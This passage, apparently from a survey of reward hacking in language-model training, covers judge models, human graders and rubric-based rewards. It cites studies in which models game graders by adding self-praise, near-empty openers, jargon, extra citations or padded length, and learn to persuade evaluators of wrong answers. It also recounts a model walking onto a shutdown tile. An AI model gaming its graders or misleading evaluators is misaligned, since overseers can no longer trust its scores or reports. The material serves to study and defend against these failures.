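The hidden score could also be misread. One puzzle contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and a safe agent should not try to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum on this puzzle, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect, walked straight onto it, and decided after the shutdown that it must have picked the object up.

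## Soft criteria: why "looks professional" rewards appearance

The leaky Python tests did little harm because the wrong programs that passed had little in common, so the model had no trick to reuse. Soft criteria tend to reward tricks that a model can reuse. A confident tone or a tidy layout, learned on one task, can raise the score of an answer to almost any question.

### How a cue comes to replace quality

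Suppose a company has an agent write market reports and accepts the ones that look professional. To find out whether a report is right, a reader would have to open the sources, redo the sums and perhaps wait a year to see whether the forecast came true. But the reader can see within five minutes how long the report is, how neatly it is laid out, how confident it sounds, how many references it has, and whether it ends with a claim that all the figures are correct. Graders treat these visible features, or cues, as evidence of quality.

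Relying on cues is reasonable for ordinary work, because an analyst who has done the research usually has more to write and cite. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that judge models rated longer answers higher, but that this link almost disappeared after controlling for human ratings of quality. The longer answers in that study therefore scored higher mostly because people also thought they were better, though people may favor length too.

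Cues are easier to produce than quality. To cite a source honestly, someone has to find and read it, but a fake reference needs only a plausible name and a year. When developers select or train on the grader's score, the first changes to spread are the ones that raise the score most easily, and those often just add cues. The cues then become weaker evidence of quality, because many of the outputs that have them have no other merit.

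*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on how often appearance is misleading. The judge models compared answers to questions about images and tended to favour whichever answer looked more informative. This cue was misleading in 32 percent of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers resampled the data so that the cue misled in half the pairs, the same judges' accuracy fell to just above chance. Optimising against such a judge would also tend to make the cue misleading more often.

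Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated five cues in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one cue while changing as little else as possible. People and models then chose between the two versions. Across four reward models and three judge models, the model's choice conflicted with that of most human raters 39.4 percent of the time. The judge models picked the version that agreed more with the user in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people picked it in about half.

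Some of this preference for appearance seems to start with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 human choices from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. Such a preference may be harmless in a single human judgement, but a reward model can learn to apply it consistently. On the rewritten pairs, the cues correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Further training on examples that marked the inflated version as worse reduced the conflict with human raters from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

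### Noise and bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random disagreement, as when two graders score the same output differently or the same judge model gives it a 6 today and a 7 tomorrow. Bias is a consistent error that depends on some feature of the output, such as an extra half point for a confident tone. Averaging many independent gradings reduces the noise but not the bias the graders share.

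*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge model that scored a financial advice assistant. Adding one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's instructions shifted the scores of unrelated answers. Such shifts look like noise across many versions of the instructions, but a developer who settles on one version keeps its biases for the whole training run.

An agent can exploit noise in the grader by retrying until a bad output passes. Keeping the highest of several scores has a similar effect. If a grader scores 16 equally good outputs and its noise has a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.8 points above the true value on average. Grading the top-scoring output again independently would show that its score was lucky. Training does little to help an agent exploit noise, because the features of one lucky output don't raise the score of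 the next.

An agent can exploit a grader's bias on the first attempt, and grading the work again does not remove the effect. Because the same feature earns the same bonus every time, the agent can learn during training to produce it. Adding graders helps only if their biases differ, and copies of one judge model have the same biases.

### Nearly empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, discovered when a training run collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), typically just "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these openers as correct.

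The criterion was nearly a hard rule, because the judge had the question and the right answer and only had to decide whether the response matched. Zhao and colleagues tried ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages, on a range of judges. They also measured how well most of the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

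| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary responses (kappa) | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o but accepted near-empty responses more than four times as often. A judge's performance on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat the outputs a model learns to produce in training. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not included in the agreement test, accepted 12.4 percent of the near-empty responses on average, but on one set of mathematics problems it accepted a blank space 57.7 percent of the time. These judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well resist these particular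 inputs.

Voting was an unreliable defence. Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. This lowered the average acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. The result doesn't separate the effect of voting from that of reasoning, because both were introduced together, but it fits the idea that voting can't remove an error that all the votes share.

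Training on counterexamples worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to the judge's training data. The resulting judge, Master-RM, almost never accepted a near-empty response, even though none of the ten test phrases appeared in the added data. It learned to resist one family of cues, but the researchers leave open whether similar phrases at the end of an answer, such as a claim to have double-checked it, would also mislead judges.

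### Answers that praise themselves

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such claims from a version of Llama 4 that Meta trained to follow complicated instructions. A judge model checked each response against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the response earned a reward only if it met all of them. Early in the work, Llama began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which led the judge to give rewards that the responses had not earned.

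He and colleagues made two changes. They trained the judge on verdicts by human experts, which raised its F1 score for agreement with such experts from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every list, requiring the response to be complete and to be clean, "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that the artifacts and overlong responses came back when they removed the two criteria. They base this on reading examples and give no count.

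### CHERRL: planting a bias and watching a model find it

In a normal training run, nobody knows the judge's biases or the true quality of an output, so it is hard to tell when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL to avoid this problem. One judge model scores each response for quality. A second checks for one chosen feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it is present. The model in training receives only the total, but the researchers can track the two parts separately.

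They planted four biases, one at a time:

- a lexical bias towards particular words, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free to ask"
- a tone bias towards blessings and warm, reassuring endings
- a self-praise bias towards responses that commend themselves
- a format bias towards a rigid structure, such as exactly three sections

They tried each on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions), for a total of eight runs. Every run used GRPO to train the small model Qwen3-4B, and both judges were copies of the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

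The model exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the step at which the total score had pulled away from the quality score and the planted feature had also become common among the top-scoring responses. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the step that came up most often. The table gives the full range in brackets.

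| Tasks | Planted bias | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 |
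| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | – | – |
| HealthBench | Format | No hacking | – | – |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good work during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means that successful responses had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. Within each set of tasks, the higher the ratio, the sooner the model learned to exploit the bias. This is probably because training on good responses also reinforces the features that accompany them, so the feature is already becoming more common before the bonus has much effect. If that is right, training will first corrupt the cues that a grader has most reason to trust. Six runs of one small model are weak evidence, though the pattern also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

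Once most of the biases were found, the frequency of the corresponding feature rose by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps. The format bias spread more slowly, apparently because the structure is hard for this model to produce. When asked for it directly, the model produced it in 66 percent of attempts, compared with at least 95 percent for the other three features.

The hacked models were also worse at the task. On a separate test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7, the model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the model trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a judge model compares pairs of answers, the instruction-following model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5.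 The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores to the same habits.

They also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training log. It can see the prompts, responses, total scores and grading criteria, but not the separate quality score or any hint about the planted bias. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a suspicious feature, measures how common that feature is at various steps and narrows down when it began to rise sharply. The better of its two versions detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates differed from the reference steps by a total of 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of those, but the change there was gradual and the estimate still fell inside the range. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also detected hacking in every run, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps depending on the underlying model.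 Simpler monitors that examined sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six.

The detector was better at identifying when the change began than what it was. In the HealthBench lexical run, for example, it labelled the problem as inflated length, although it cited the "feel free" phrases as evidence. All six test runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. Moya and colleagues proved that no monitor of the training log can be guaranteed to work without knowledge of the task. The detector's success doesn't contradict this, because it had the grading criteria. The problem was also easy to notice, since any reader can tell that something is wrong when a medical answer ends with self-praise. A well-disguised factual error would be harder to detect.

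### People as graders

People rely on cues too, and citations are the best-studied example. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes from users who compared answers from AI systems that could search the web. Users preferred answers with more citations, and an irrelevant citation helped an answer nearly as much as one that supported the claim beside it (estimated effects of 0.27 and 0.29). In a competition described in *OmniScientist* (2025), the number of citations had an almost decisive effect on votes for literature reviews, and entries that cited fewer but more important works often lost.

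Researchers who compare answers about scientific literature seem less swayed by appearance. *SciArena* (2025) reports that they favoured citations that supported the text, and that length influenced them less than half as much as it influenced Search Arena users. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses 12,249 of the SciArena votes, controlling for each answer's length, content and model. Voters slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, but extra citations in themselves counted against an answer. In a second, much smaller set of expert votes, mismatches between the in-text citations and the reference list also counted against an answer.

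The experts in both sets could open the cited sources, but the four judge models that Hou and colleagues tested on the same answers could not. Two of the models strongly favoured longer answers, while a third marked answers down for extra citations far more heavily than people did. The experts' better judgement may be due to their access to the sources, their knowledge of the subject, or both, and none of these studies separates the two effects.

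An agent's explanation of its own answer is another cue. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people mathematics, physics and chemistry exam problems that were too hard for them, along with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61 percent of the right answers and about 53 percent of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 75 percent of the right answers and about 58 percent of the wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against it accepted 68 percent and about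 47 percent, and this was the only condition in which people accepted clearly fewer wrong answers than with no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing. This is slightly stronger than their numbers support, because acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

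These experiments measured people's reactions to explanations, but nobody had trained the AI systems on those reactions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study that did something close to that. It trained a model to answer questions about long stories, using a reward model that imitated human preferences, and then gave people three minutes to judge each answer. After training, the share of answers people approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, but accuracy hardly changed. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent.

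In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the reward model had never received the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model in training had received only a short piece of the story, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough to answer the question. It could hardly learn to be right, so it could only learn to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared.

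They reran only one of the original three set-ups and did not repeat the human ratings. They also don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their result changes the lesson of the original study. Without the facts, an agent can offer only plausible answers and a grader can reward only plausibility. When both could see the story, answering correctly was the easier way for the agent to score well.

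### When a soft judgement is good enough

Despite these faults, soft criteria let a judge catch problems that nobody listed, which hard rules can't do. Anyone watching the boat circle the lagoon in flames would have known that it wasn't racing, even without a rule against circling. Meta's "weird artifacts" criterion, which is soft, covers self-congratulation in wordings that He and colleagues had never seen, although by then they knew roughly what to look for.

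Some qualities also have no agreed test. Two good editors can disagree about whether a condolence letter sounds sincere. Counting sympathetic words instead would make the check more consistent but much easier to game. Even where a right answer exists, a judge model can be more accurate than a program on ordinary work. On an answer-checking benchmark that Zhao and colleagues used, a fixed program for comparing mathematical answers was right 67 percent of the time and GPT-4o was right 94 percent.

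A soft judgement is safest when little optimisation has gone into pleasing the grader. An editor who reads one draft is in a much better position than a judge model that scores every response in a training run, where the easiest planted bias took hold after 68 steps. But a model already trained on human feedback may have habits that please graders in general, so even a single draft may mislead the editor.

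The grader also needs enough knowledge to recognise bad work and enough time to look for it. The evidence should come, as far as possible, from somewhere other than the agent, such as the cited page, the airline's booking record, a run of the program, or another model's case against the answer. If the agent writes the work, the summary and the assurance that the work is complete, the grader is mostly judging how well the agent writes.

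## Rubrics: splitting a soft judgement into yes-or-no items

Tone and layout can sway a judge model deciding whether a medical answer is good. They matter less if the judge checks whether the answer states the dose, gives the reason for it and uses the patient's body weight. A rubric is a list of narrow criteria like these, called items. The judge marks each item as met or not met, and a program combines the marks into a score using a weight assigned to each item.

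### From a list of items to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models with rubrics on medical and scientific questions, many of which have no single answer that a program can check. For a question x and a response y, the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of item j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between questions with different numbers of items. RLVR is the special case of a single item that a program marks.

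One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is risky. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric, with the weights the researchers used in training, to two invented answers. The long answer explains everything but recommends 450 mEq. The short one recommends about 150 mEq because a full correction would be risky.

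| Item | Weight | Long answer, wrong dose | Short answer, right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
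| Interprets the measure of acidity | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Does not give the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Score | 5.3 | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The long answer scores much higher even though its dose is three times too large. In a weighted sum, points gained on any item can make up for points lost on any other, and the dose is worth only 1.0 of the 5.3 points.

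Gunjal and colleagues wanted rubrics to be a middle way between RLVR, which needs a checkable answer, and reward models, which need many human comparisons and learn to reward surface features such as length. A rubric also lets a person see why a response got its score. Language models wrote most of the team's rubrics, usually from a reference answer.

The method was tested on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. A small model trained on a judge's unguided ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9 percent. When the judge also saw a reference answer, the trained model scored 31.7 percent, and when it saw a rubric based on that answer, 35.9 percent. Rubrics written without the reference answer gave 32.0 percent, so the reference answer accounts for a good part of the benefit. In the rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall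 mark. This worked somewhat better than a weighted sum of marks for each item, although the weighted sum has since become the usual method.

### When the grader credits items that the answer does not meet

Rubric training can go wrong because the grader marks items incorrectly, or because the rubric is a poor guide to quality even when marked correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied these problems separately. For both medical and science questions, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with a weak grader and once with a strong one.

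The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. For comparison, a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical items and 76 percent of science items, and the strong grader agreed on 92 percent of each.

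Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test questions per subject. The researchers picked out the newly credited items, which the training grader accepted now but had not accepted 25 steps earlier. They defined the exploitation rate as

(weight of newly credited items that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited items).

If the new credits weigh 100 in total and the panel unanimously rejects items weighing 39, the rate is 39 percent. An item counts as exploited only if every judge rejects it, so the measure is conservative.

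Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak grader, showed nearly the same rise as the smaller model.

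These rates cover only new credits, and they can rise either because false credits become more common or because real gains become rarer. The panel's score for the medical model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Its HealthBench score rose from 21 percent to 29 percent, then fell to 28 percent, while the model trained with the strong grader reached 32 percent and stayed there. Training with the weak grader still improved the model, but most of the credit it gained late in training was undeserved.

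The panel is an imperfect reference. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. The strong grader scored about 80, so some of the "exploited" items in its runs may be the panel's mistakes. The weak grader scored about 75, only four to six points behind the strong grader in each subject, but it gave roughly seven times as many false credits during training. As with the near-empty answers that fooled Qwen2.5-72B, agreement with people on ordinary responses was a poor predictor of how well the grader would resist exploitation in training.

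Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 false credits by type. The bicarbonate rubric can illustrate each one:

- **Partly met items (36.0 percent).** The item makes several demands, and the grader accepts an answer that meets only some. For example, it credits an answer for using the patient's weight and blood values when the answer mentions only the weight.
- **Unstated content (34.6 percent).** The grader fills in something that the answer leaves out. An answer says to give only part of the full dose, without saying why, and the grader credits it with the explanation.
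- **Loose matching (29.4 percent).** The grader accepts a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the exact claim. A general remark about acidic blood earns credit for interpreting this patient's result.

The mix of tricks barely changed between graders, subjects or stages of training. The model produced more of the answers that graders already tended to misjudge, rather than new kinds of trick. An answer that touches on many topics in vague terms can earn undeserved credit on almost any question. That may be why exploitation of the rubrics grew, while the share of wrong programs that passed the leaky Python tests stayed level.

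Running three frontier judges throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also tested a warning sign that needs no judge. They collected the model's answers when it saw both the question and the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers became when it saw only the question. The difference shrinks as the model learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, this measure tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. The measure can help indicate when to stop training, but it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric, because the answers used as the target are themselves written with the rubric in view.

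### Correct marks, worse answers

A better grader does not help if the rubric measures answer quality poorly. In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they did not. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, were as follows.

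| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had also grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

No people took part in this comparison, and the instructions may have biased it. The judges had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it counts against what the training had encouraged.

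Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics give too much credit for including things. They had a language model classify 12,956 items from 500 prompts. Items that require something to be present, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X" or a reminder to see a doctor, made up 90.2 percent of the weight. Items that require the answer to be correct or to leave something out, such as not inventing eligibility criteria, made up 8.6 percent. During training, the share of presence items that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for the second group fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

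The imbalance arises because an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is correlational. For a given question, answers that met more presence items tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false did not change with the number of presence items met, so the extra errors seem to come from answers containing more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the rubric's balance would change the result, and list this as a next step.

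Adding negative items may not be enough. In an earlier experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained with and without items about pitfalls and got the same HealthBench score, 37.2 percent. They suspect that the models writing the rubrics were bad at predicting which mistakes would matter.

### How adding up the marks contributes

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a different cause, the weighted sum itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, then used a judge model to score its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on for the main decision, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

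Training with the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor in text.

The researchers then either changed only how the marks were combined, leaving the wording of every item the same, or still added up the marks but changed something else.

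| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

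When items are grouped, an answer earns nothing for meeting an easy item unless it also meets the difficult ones in the group. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Making answers 42 percent shorter recovered almost none, so length alone was not the problem. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also adds a failure clause to each group, which cancels the whole group's credit if the answer does something specific, such as delaying urgent care.

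The incentive was visible even before training. Editing the untrained model's answers to name one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. It adds up the group scores, so a model can still gain by writing more. The experiment therefore shows that the sum causes part of the damage, and does not rule out the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues propose.

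The damage also varies by subject. For writing tasks, two judge models without a rubric both preferred the trained model almost every time. For science, one of them preferred the untrained model in 1 percent of pairs and the other in 90 percent. A judge without a rubric is therefore unreliable too, and the physicians' criteria are better evidence of harm than either judge's preference.

### Dropping items at random

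In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the existing rubrics but removed a random subset of items from each one at every training step. They scored all responses to a question on the same remaining items, so the scores stayed comparable. This was meant to stop a trick that satisfies one item, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to seem well organised, from earning a reward every time. On average, dropping items does not change which responses training favours, but it adds noise, especially to responses whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted item.

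GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, provided the marks used in training, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, tracked quality on questions from other benchmarks. When no rubric items were dropped, the stronger judge's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's score was 28.2 percent with no items dropped and 30.1 percent with about half dropped. In science, the corresponding scores were 50.4 and 57.4 percent. Dropping 60 percent of the medical items did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining items no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

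Rubrics often contain several items with nearly the same requirement. If three such items each have an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar items together, which improved results further in both subjects and at every model size.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the items dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropout left peak scores about the same in medicine and raised them by at most a few points in science, so it would add little for a developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there. In the medical runs, the share of items that the weaker judge credited and the stronger judge rejected fell only from 40.4 to 37.2 percent. Dropout also cannot add items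 that are missing from the rubric.

### Programs first, judges for the rest

Another approach is to take as much of the marking as possible away from judge models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images, with a method called RLR3. For example, an item might require the answer to give the time on a clock as 2:35. A language model that hasn't seen the right answer copies the time from the response, and a program compares it with 2:35. About 61 percent of the items in the grader's training data can be checked this way.

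A judge model marks the remaining items by comparing the response with a written reference. It is not given the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it. RLR3 also labels some items as essential. A response that fails any of these gets zero reward, so extra detail cannot make up for a wrong answer.

The researchers tested the grader on 1,000 deliberately bad responses. The table shows how often it gave undeserved credit, in percent.

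| Bad response | RLR3 | Without the program | Right answers visible to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Irrelevant | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0 | 21.2 | 22.4 |

On ordinary responses, accuracy was about 95 percent in all three versions.

The improvement is modest, which shows the limits of adding a program as the last step. On responses written to fool the grader, items checked by a program received false credit more often (21.4 percent) than items marked by a judge (13.7 percent). The program compares values exactly, but a language model still has to find the value in the response, and it can pick one that was not given as the answer.

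Models trained with RLR3 averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 percent across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 percent for RLVR on the same data and 73.5 percent before training. These gains reflect the whole method, including the extra items and the rule about essential ones, so they do not show how much the program checks contributed. Yu and colleagues also note that frontier models write the rubrics in advance. If a rubric leaves out an important step, that step goes unchecked even when the marking is accurate.

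### Rubrics that can tell the best answers apart

*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that most of these remedies act during training and leave faults in the rubric in place. It repairs the rubric before training starts. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also works on the rubric beforehand, and argues that the faults that matter most are those that affect the highest-scoring answers.

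Their argument starts from training with a KL penalty. The ideal result of such training gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where π_ref is the original model and β is the price of drifting from it. The exponential makes high scores count far more than low ones. With β at 0.1, a score of 1.0 multiplies a response's original probability by 148 times as much as a score of 0.5 does. Confusing two bad answers therefore does little harm, but giving top marks to a mediocre answer does a lot. In the researchers' calculations, a reward that ranked only the best 10 percent of answers correctly came close to the ideal result under moderate optimisation. A reward that reversed the order of the best answers led to collapse.

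Ordinary rubrics often give several strong answers the same score. To separate such answers, Zhang and colleagues collected responses from strong models and selected the two that scored highest on the current rubric. A language model then turned the differences between those two into new rubric items. They repeated the process with the updated rubric. In one example, two good answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the model added an item requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

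When trained on the initial rubrics, a model with 8 billion parameters won 21.7 percent of comparisons between its medical answers and those of a stronger model. Its win rate was 22.4 percent with rubrics from one round using two good answers, 26.5 percent when the two answers were excellent, and 34.4 percent after four rounds using answers from a more varied group of models. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, which favours the method, but the HealthBench score also rose, from 30.0 to 35.1 percent.

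The refined rubrics were still poor at choosing between two strong answers, the job they were designed for. They picked the answer that GPT-4.1 preferred 47.9 percent of the time, up from 40.3 percent for the initial rubrics, with ties counted as errors. In longer runs, they delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. The new items may also add to the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. In the medical rubrics, 16.7 percent of the changes required the answer to state something explicitly, while 6.6 percent introduced penalties or prohibitions.

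### Adding items during training

A rubric written in advance cannot anticipate every habit a model will pick up. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full score as one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

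The method revises the rubric at every training step. For each question, a language model compares eight pairs of responses, one in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and writes new weighted items about them. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight new items to the original list for that step. Some target gaming directly, such as an item against listing too many things.

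Rezaei and colleagues also show that if the true reward is a weighted sum that includes items missing from the rubric, the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of those items. Adding a relevant item to the rubric therefore lowers that limit, though they say their method does not recover the full list.

On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline model, the untrained model won 30.0 percent of the time. Training with fixed, human-written rubrics raised this to 46.4 percent, and revising the rubrics during training raised it to 55.0 percent. Correcting the score for the judge's preference for longer answers removed the whole gain from the fixed rubrics and most of the gain from revising them. The corrected win rates were 28.2 percent for the untrained model, 28.0 percent with fixed rubrics and 30.4 percent with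 revised ones.

The revised rubrics did better than the fixed ones on every reported benchmark, including science questions with known answers, where accuracy rose from 36.2 to 38.1 percent. Still, the method depends on a language model detecting what is wrong and correctly identifying which difference is an improvement. If both responses in a pair contain the same invented fact, comparing them will not expose it.

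## Tests, exact answers and proofs: what objective rules fix and what they miss

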